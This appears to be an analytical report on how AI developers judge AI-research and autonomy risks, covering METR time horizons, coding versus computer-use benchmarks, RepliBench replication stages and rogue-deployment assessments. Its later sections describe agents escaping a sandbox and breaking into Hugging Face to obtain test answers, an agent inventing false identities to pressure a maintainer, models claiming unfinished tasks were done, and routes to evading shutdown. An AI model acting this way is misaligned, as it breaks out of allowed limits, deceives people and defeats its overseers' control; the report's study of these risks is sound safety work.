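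The reasoning is sound if the stronger model is below the threshold and the tests rank the two correctly. It saves Anthropic from repeating a difficult assessment for every minor release. But it makes the decisions about Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 depend on earlier decisions about the Mythos models. If Anthropic misjudged the Mythos models, it would repeat the mistake in every comparison with them.

### Google DeepMind looks at its own research

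The October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes what Google DeepMind calls a holistic assessment of the risks from AI research. The assessment found that AI research has not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

Both findings concern Google DeepMind's own research rather than a model's test scores, which fits a threshold that now depends on whether a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development. They also show a limit of coding tests. A model could automate all the programming in a research project without making the project much faster, if the researchers were mostly waiting for computing time or deciding what to try next.

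Mowshowitz quotes the report's summary, in which Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching its levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness. The levels for AI research are not on that list. He notes that all three developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the overall picture. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture and respects the spirit of its rules, and fails completely otherwise. He finds the decisions so far reasonable, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

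None of the three developers appears to have announced that a model has reached its AI research threshold, though it is unclear which threshold was behind Anthropic's reported step in November 2026.

| Model | Developer's conclusion | What the conclusion mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4 | Staff survey and judgement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Below the automated research threshold | Staff experience, with a capability-index slope |
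| Claude Opus 4.8 | No advance on Anthropic's best model | Comparison with that model |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Below the automated research threshold | Lower scores than Mythos 5 on every automated test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below High for self-improvement | One coding test and four research tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No significant acceleration of AI research | Assessment of Google DeepMind's own research |

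Of these six conclusions, only the ones on Astra and Sonnet 5 rest mainly on automated tests.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to publish figures on AI's share of their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. This percentage counts a routine line of code the same as one that tests an important idea, and it leaves out the work of choosing the idea.

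Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure something closer to research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had been writing four-fifths of the code three months earlier, so judging by code alone would have greatly overstated how much of the research was automated.

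Anthropic used Claude models to make the index's ratings, so errors in Claude's ratings of its own contribution could distort the total. The share of work that AI leads can also rise without speeding up progress, for instance if people spend the time they save checking the AI's work. The index is therefore more directly relevant to Anthropic's staff-replacement condition than to its acceleration condition.

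OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

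The announcement came three days after OpenAI had placed Astra below High. Both statements can be true, because an intern who needs regular help is less useful than the mid-career assistant in OpenAI's definition of High. But the rating depends heavily on the comparison OpenAI chooses. OpenAI can reasonably say that its model is not a good enough assistant to reach High, even though a few days of skilled work is more than the half-day tasks that Anthropic once used as its checkpoint.

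### What outsiders have checked

Outside testers examined several of Astra's abilities before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, covered its knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular covered its hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked at abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI does not name an outside tester for self-improvement.

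The hacking results show why a second measurement is useful. OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a browser and on a hardened operating system. Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The testers used different targets and conditions, so neither result refutes the other, but together they show that measured hacking ability depends on the test.

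Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 report follows the same pattern. It has a section on independent testing under each of its misuse risks (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) but none under its assessment of AI research.

Some outside reviews examine developers' test reports rather than the models themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, compares how seven developers reported their tests, including how much detail they gave and whether they compared their models with people. A review like this can show that a company ran no tests or left out a human comparison, but not that a reported score is wrong.

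There are practical reasons for the gap. The debugging test uses OpenAI's confidential experiments, and KernelGen uses OpenAI's own chips, so an outsider could not repeat either without access to the company's systems. The newer internal measures are even harder to check. An outside team can run SWE-bench on a released model in an afternoon, but to verify that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research, it would need Anthropic's project records and a way to decide who led each task.

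## How well does programming skill predict other work by agents?

Programming skill predicts other abilities fairly well across all released models, but much less well among models of the same generation. Coding and computer-use scores have risen together for years, but two models with almost the same coding score can differ widely on office work or unfamiliar problems. A developer that uses coding tests to judge general autonomy can therefore misjudge a particular model.

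### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it to express AI ability in a unit people understand. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.) It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve:

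log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The number a reflects the model's ability, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

The average slope b in METR's original suite was about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

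METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

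*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the current suite's 228 tasks into 157 software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research engineering projects and 66 software actions that take under a minute. The suite is therefore almost entirely technical. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. METR warns that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

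Even within software, the same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, a warning it added in May 2026 with its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

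### The gap between coding and computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science questions, programming, video understanding and computer use. It used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. METR calculated the horizons from published scores and its own estimates of how long people needed for the tasks, and ran almost no new experiments. Where it had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed the 0.6 slope from its software suite.

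Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Computer-use horizons, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would therefore have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes when operating a desktop or a website.

But the computer-use horizons grew about as fast, and METR put them roughly two years behind. That lag fits the size of the gap, since a horizon that doubles every four months takes just under two years to grow fiftyfold. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

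These results are now dated, and were uncertain when METR published them. METR was especially unsure about OSWorld because it had no scores for individual tasks. Poor tools may also have caused part of the gap, since OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still cites the gap of 40 to 100 times.

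*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a much wider range of work. Experienced workers judged AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the American economy. Models from the third quarter of 2025 did more than 70% of tasks lasting about an hour and a half well enough for a manager to accept the result without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%.

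In METR's formula, this corresponds to a slope of about 0.08, far below the 0.25 METR required to calculate a horizon. The workers estimated the task lengths themselves, and errors in those estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is. The models also only wrote answers and did not operate software. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a four-hour coding horizon can do four-hour tasks in another job.

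### Operating a desktop

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks in real desktop software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that people completed about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed just over 40%. By August 2026 the best system had reached 90.2% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%.

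The best coding models were also good at these short tasks. R&D World (2026) compared five models on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of the bug-fixing test that developers used for their checkpoints. GPT-5.5 had the lowest scores on both, 58.6% in coding and 78.7% in computer use. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% in coding and 85.0% in computer use. The other three, all Claude models, fell between them in coding and scored between 83.4% and 85.4% in computer use. Scores on the two tests were closely related, though four of the five models come from one company.

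*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced much longer tasks. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's instructions, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records and recovering the employee's details from an old report. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it, and respond to a new email that changes the claim while it works. Two people completed each task before it was accepted, so the tasks are possible. The expense task is close to the holiday-flat agent's daily work, except that the bank and email are simulated.

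The benchmark's tasks have about 27 checkpoints each on average. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task, and the full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% and a full-completion score of zero.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had completed 41.7% of the tasks with a partial score of 77.9%, so it earned about 62% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, notes that Anthropic reported these figures itself and changed some of the tasks and grading. OpenAI reported partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for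 GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score comes from the offline part of the benchmark, which contains 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

Agents with similar partial credit can differ widely in how many tasks they complete. Simular Sai, an agent built for computer use, earned 73.0% partial credit and completed 28.25% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.9% partial credit and completed 36.1%.

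METR's method provides an estimate of how far computer use lags behind software engineering. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 1.6 hours and METR's slope of 0.6 applied, Fable 5.1's full-completion score would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 65 minutes. Software horizons were around 100 minutes in spring 2025, so a lag of a year and a half to two years still looks about right. If the best models now have software horizons of at least 16 hours, those horizons are at least about fifteen times longer. These estimates are very crude because the two suites have different rules for success and OSWorld 2.0 has no established slope.

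The kinds of mistakes agents make matter more than the exact size of the gap. OSWorld 2.0 reports that agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. They rarely failed at coding or basic control of the screen. A developer could reduce the more common failures without making its model a better programmer, and a coding test might show no change.

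Agents can also use programming to complete tasks in computer-use benchmarks, though. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct requests to software and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the graphical interface. Coding and computer-use scores therefore agree partly because models use code instead of the graphical interface. An agent that had to work entirely through a bank's website might do much worse than its computer-use score suggests.

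Agents may also show weaknesses on other platforms. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, describes a test published in late November that covers phones as well as desktops and the web. There were still significant gaps between the performance of agents and people.

### Online services, businesses and office work

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3% and 84.4% in R&D World's comparison, although Opus 4.8 was more than ten points ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. Mythos 5 did best on BrowseComp, scoring 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents worked together.

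Newer models differ more on business workflows than on coding. The figures below are from Tabbit's reproduction of a comparison published with Claude Fable 5.1. CursorBench tests agents on coding. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that connects online services, and is the closest of these tests to tool calling. GDPval-AA rates professional documents and other office work (higher is better).

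| Model | CursorBench (coding) | AutomationBench (business workflows) | GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | OSWorld 2.0, full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.4% | 31.4% | 1853 | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.5% | 17.1% | 1723 | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 26.9% | 1824 | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 19.6% | 1711 | Not given |

Fable 5.1 leads in every column, as we would expect if one general ability explained all the scores. But Fable 5 is second in coding and last in business workflows. Opus 5, from the same company, scores half a point lower than Fable 5 in coding and almost ten points higher in workflows. A developer with only the coding scores would have thought the two models were about equally capable.

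Vending-Bench puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The difficulty is keeping the business on course through so many decisions. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did best at "high" reasoning effort, not at the maximum setting.

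Tests of paid work mostly use assignments that somebody has already defined. The original GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and compares AI work with that of human professionals. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 fields, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how agents complete them in real software, using the screen and typed commands. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on this test by 5.5 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Nine of the 122 tasks did not count towards Fable's score, so the two scores are not fully comparable.

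OpenAI has also tested its models on everyday tasks, such as planning meals and filling in online forms. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. People who knew the tasks well wrote the grading criteria.

These tests measure general agent ability better than software repair does, but they still leave out much of what a self-employed person does. The agent is given the assignment and the files, and it doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price or collect on an unpaid invoice. The price of a job is also not a reliable measure of its difficulty. METR found no significant relationship between what freelance programming jobs paid and whether OpenAI's o1 could do them.

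### One general ability, or several?

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to having many of them. If people who do well on one kind of test usually do well on the others, a common factor may explain part of their scores. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI models.

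Epoch AI based its Capabilities Index on the assumption that a single underlying ability explains how models score across benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical model, which places AI models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. When the index combined 39 benchmarks, this scale predicted most individual scores well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also analysed the data without assuming a single scale. It looked for the weighted combination of benchmarks that captured the most variation between models. The best one captured about half, and its main weights were all positive, so models that did better on one of those tests tended to do better on the others. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category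 and 0.68 for those in different categories. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in exactly the same order, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

The other half of the variation includes noise and perhaps a second ability. Epoch AI found a weaker pattern in which some models did well at agent tasks, including OSWorld, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. It called this "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models showed it most strongly. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. It also separates agent skills from mathematical skill more clearly than it separates interface skill from coding, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code.

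Other researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* describes one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. The number depends partly on which tests and models a researcher includes. A researcher who uses few tests of negotiation or long-running work cannot tell whether those are separate abilities.

Differences in model age can also raise the correlation between AI scores. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Among models released around the same time, one score can be a poor guide to another, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary across children of all ages but is a poor guide to it among seven-year-olds.

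Models released around the same time can match in programming skill but differ widely on other tasks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. But on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently agents learn the rules of unfamiliar games, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%.

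In a robotics test from November, nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, while Fable 5.1 came last with 29.1, despite its strong scores for coding and computer use. Even when a task consists of writing code, success can depend on abilities that ordinary coding tests do not measure.

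### What a correlation implies for risk

A simple calculation shows why the strength of the correlation matters. Suppose a developer standardises past models' scores for coding and agent ability, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The developer considers agent ability above 1 dangerous. A new model scores 0.5 on coding, and nobody has tested it as an agent.

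If the correlation is r, the model's expected agent ability is 0.5 × r, and its actual ability varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.9, the expected ability is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.436. The danger level is then (1 − 0.45) ÷ 0.436 = 1.26 standard deviations above the expected value, so under a normal distribution the model has about a 10% chance of exceeding it. With a correlation of 0.6, the distance shrinks to (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 19%.

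The table also includes a weak programmer, with a coding score of −0.5.

| Correlation between coding and agent ability | Chance of danger if coding is 0.5 | Chance of danger if coding is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 5% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% |

With no correlation, a model has a 16% chance of being above the danger level, whatever its coding score, because 16% of all models are above it. With a correlation of only 0.6, a coding score of 0.5 raises the developer's estimate to 19%, so the developer learns little from that score.

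For the weak programmer, the same change in correlation greatly changes the chance of danger. At 0.9, the chance is less than one in two thousand, so a developer could reasonably skip further tests. At 0.6, it is about one in twenty, more than a hundred times higher. A coding checkpoint exempts this kind of model from closer testing. Epoch AI's median correlation between different categories, 0.68, is close to the 0.7 row, but it covers many kinds of benchmark and is not specific to coding and agent ability.

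### Why the next model could be different

No leading model is known to be strong at interfaces and weak at code. The nearest candidates are small models trained to operate screens. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists two of these, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B at 52.3% and EvoCUA-8B at 46.1%, well above the much larger general models Gemini 3 Pro (20.7%) and GPT-5.2 (8.6%).

This is weak evidence that interface skill can come from special training. Wizwand collects results from different sources, and an unsuitable setup might explain the general models' very low scores. The small specialists may well be poor programmers, but their computer-use scores do not establish that. They are also far behind today's best general models at operating a desktop. So a frontier model with high agent ability but little programming skill, which a coding checkpoint would miss, remains hypothetical.

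Whether an agent could excel at other work but program poorly depends on why AI abilities have risen together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, but in the contingent world a company could train an excellent purchasing agent while spending almost nothing on training it to program.

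Developers have had a practical reason to concentrate on code. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites the idea that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check. Tests can check code in seconds, while it may take months to discover whether a negotiation damaged a business relationship. If coding has been ahead mainly for this reason, better ways of checking other work could help agents improve at it without any further rise in coding scores. Epoch AI notes that developers are already investing heavily in training environments for particular industries. It treats this as possible evidence for the contingent world, though the training might also generalise well.

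The tools around a model can also change how well its programming skill predicts its other work. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could make one tool call at a time and 18.2% when it could make several. In an experiment with physical robot arms, improved control software raised the success of OpenAI's Astra at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. The underlying model was the same in each comparison, so its score on a fixed coding test would not have changed.

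## Could an agent do serious harm through interfaces and services with little programming?

An agent that programs badly can still do damage if its owner has given it money and accounts and has stopped watching it. Keeping itself running outside its developer's control would be harder, because some of the steps take technical skill. The agents behind the serious incidents of 2026 were all strong programmers, so those incidents don't show what a weaker one could do. In one case, though, the agent also tried deception, inventing false identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into approving its code.

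### What an agent would need to survive on its own

METR defined rogue replication, in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and to evade shutdown. The definition does not mention programming. METR treats rogue replication and automated AI research as the two main precursors of an AI takeover.

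*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers while staying out of human control. AISI identified these abilities by adapting fault tree analysis, a method in which engineers start from a failure and work back to everything that must happen first.

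The table combines the first two abilities as copying. It splits the third into money, accounts and computing power because their requirements differ. The judgements about skills are rough and are not AISI's.

| Stage | Programming | Computer use or tool calling | Persuading people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Optional | Yes | Often |
| Accounts and identity | Little | Yes | Sometimes |
| Computing power | Little, if the agent rents it | Yes | Rarely |
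| Copying | A lot, unless a company hosts the model | Yes | Rarely |
| Persistence | A lot, if the agent runs its own servers | Yes | When a bank or supplier asks questions |

An agent can earn money without programming, as the holiday-flat agent does through booking sites and dealings with guests. Opening an account also mostly involves filling in forms, until the bank or cloud provider checks the customer's identity. Better programming skills would not give an agent the passport it lacks. A human accomplice would solve this problem, as would an owner who had already put the accounts in her own name.

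Renting a computer is then an online purchase. Programming matters most when the agent copies itself. It needs considerable hacking skill if it must take its own weights from a developer's protected computers, but if the weights have already been stolen or published, it mainly needs to know how to install and run a large model.

A third possibility needs far less skill. Many agents run on a model that a company hosts and sells by the request. Such an agent consists of a fairly short program, some instructions and a paid account, so a second copy needs a second account but not the model's weights. However, the company can close the account. If only the developer hosts the model, the agent has not really escaped the developer's control. If the weights are public and dozens of companies host the model, an agent that loses one supplier can try to buy access from another.

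Persistence also requires both technical work and dealing with people. An agent that runs its own servers has to repair them when hardware or software fails. It also has to respond when a bank freezes its account or a supplier asks difficult questions. The agent could pay a hosting company to handle much of the maintenance, but it would still have to deal with banks and suppliers.

### What the replication tests found

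AISI tested seven frontier models on 20 task families in the spring of 2025, simulating outside services where it could. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the families. It scored above 50% on the hardest version of nine.

These scores are generous because a model had ten attempts at a task and needed only one success, as in Anthropic's first replication test. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to score 50%. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would achieve against a bank that blocks applicants after the second failure.

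The models did best when they had a well-defined interface. They navigated cloud providers' websites, rented suitable machines and handled cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed the simulated identity check completely. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic defences and to set up agents that would keep running.

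Two of those three obstacles were technical, but the third, the identity check, would still have stopped a much better programmer in 2025. An agent with excellent office skills and a willing accomplice would have passed the check but failed to install itself anywhere, unless it could rely on a hosted model. AISI expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check, so that barrier may not have lasted.

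AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Meanwhile, models' success rate on AISI's software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. The two abilities rose together, much as coding and computer-use scores have.

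The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 were still strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at copying and persistence. The weakest stage matters more than the average because an agent has to get through every stage. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at four stages and 5% of the time at the fifth would average 65%, slightly better than AISI's headline figure, but its chance of completing the whole sequence at the first attempt would be about 2% (0.8⁴ × 0.05). Raising the weak stage to 80% would lift that chance to 33%. An agent's progress towards independence could therefore look slow for years and then become very fast if it improved at its weakest stage.

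AISI concluded that models at the time were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Its tasks were simplified, and an agent in the real world would also have to avoid detection throughout, so a high score does not prove that a model could survive on its own. A model that fails some of the tasks probably could not, but failure is imperfect evidence because some models' low scores partly reflected unwillingness. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

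*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since tested copying from end to end. An agent had to break into another machine and get a working model running there without human help. The Claude and GPT agents copied an open-weight model rather than their own weights, so the test did not measure whether they could escape from their developers. The task was also purely technical and did not require agents to earn money or persuade anyone.

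### Judging replication from software tasks

METR's November 2025 evaluation used evidence about programming to judge the risk of replication. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. Its deliberately high projection of the trend put OpenAI's models at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, less than it considered necessary for catastrophic risk.

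METR illustrated what lay beyond that limit by listing tasks it thought would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours. One was setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails. This task describes the technical half of persistence well, and it supports the idea that an agent needs advanced engineering skill to keep itself running.

METR's main argument, however, was that a coding score gives a rough upper limit on what an agent can do in other kinds of work. It had seen agents solve hard coding problems that take people an hour and then make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An agent hiding from fraud investigators would need to be much more reliable than the benchmarks required.

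This reasoning was sound for the models METR had seen, but like a coding checkpoint, it could fail for an agent trained mainly to buy, sell and negotiate. The estimate is also out of date. METR later measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already above its high projection for OpenAI.

By early 2026 METR was less reassuring about agents inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected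 that within months agents could plausibly make such deployments substantially more robust.

An agent in that position can skip several stages. It already works on a network with many powerful computers, under an account that its employer opened, so it doesn't need the commercial skills to earn money or satisfy a bank. It does need to hide from expert colleagues and monitoring software, which is more technical work.

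METR's conclusion is somewhat credible because the companies could not veto the public report. But they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have silently left the project before approving the report's release. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

### What people use agents for

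Most of the evidence about agents at work comes from programming, because programmers adopted them first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through the company's public service. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent.

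Counting tool calls exaggerates the share of programming. A coding agent may make two hundred calls in an afternoon by repeatedly editing the same files, while an agent that pays one large invoice makes only one. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It also sees only its own customers' tool calls, and may not know what safeguards those customers have added.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, and Anthropic's example was sending an email to a customer. But the sample contained about a million calls, so about 8,000 seemed irreversible and roughly 270,000 appeared to have no person involved.

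Anthropic also had Claude score the actions for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Among its five examples of high-risk groups, hiding backdoors in software scored highest for risk, at 6.0. Another involved deploying fixes to live web applications. The other three had little to do with writing software: moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4), and responding to fires (3.6). Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk.

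Many of these actions may have been tests or simulations, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place. Even so, the examples suggest that risk depends more on what an agent's actions affect than on whether it is programming, since even a simple instruction can cause a dangerous mistake with sodium.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that organisations are deploying autonomous AI systems in critical sectors such as finance, where some transfer cryptocurrency and other assets. An agent with that job already has access to money and accounts, and RepliBench treats obtaining these as an obstacle to replication. The agent could lose or misdirect the money even if it could not replicate.

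People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention.

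Uninterrupted stretches of work at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch remained about 45 seconds. The growth was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause. Part of the growth probably came from people trusting the same model to do more.

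Anthropic later examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It noted that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. It also asked whether people with no formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. If they can, a person's inability to program no longer offers much protection against misuse. That would not show that the agent can do without programming, because the agent would be writing the code.

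### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking. The models had no direct internet access, only a restricted route for installing software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

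The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's account in July had emphasised their search for solutions.

The agents' most important skill was hacking, at a level few people could match. They attacked real systems without seeing the source code. They used login details that other people had left exposed, so they did not have to earn money or open accounts in their own names. OpenAI identified four accounts the agents accessed this way, on four services. The agents used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also used ordinary public web tools without breaking into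 them.

So an agent that programs well can avoid the commercial stages of replication by taking what it needs, and an agent with money can avoid some of the technical stages by buying services. Because either set of skills can replace the other if it is good enough, it is difficult to name one ability whose absence would guarantee safety.

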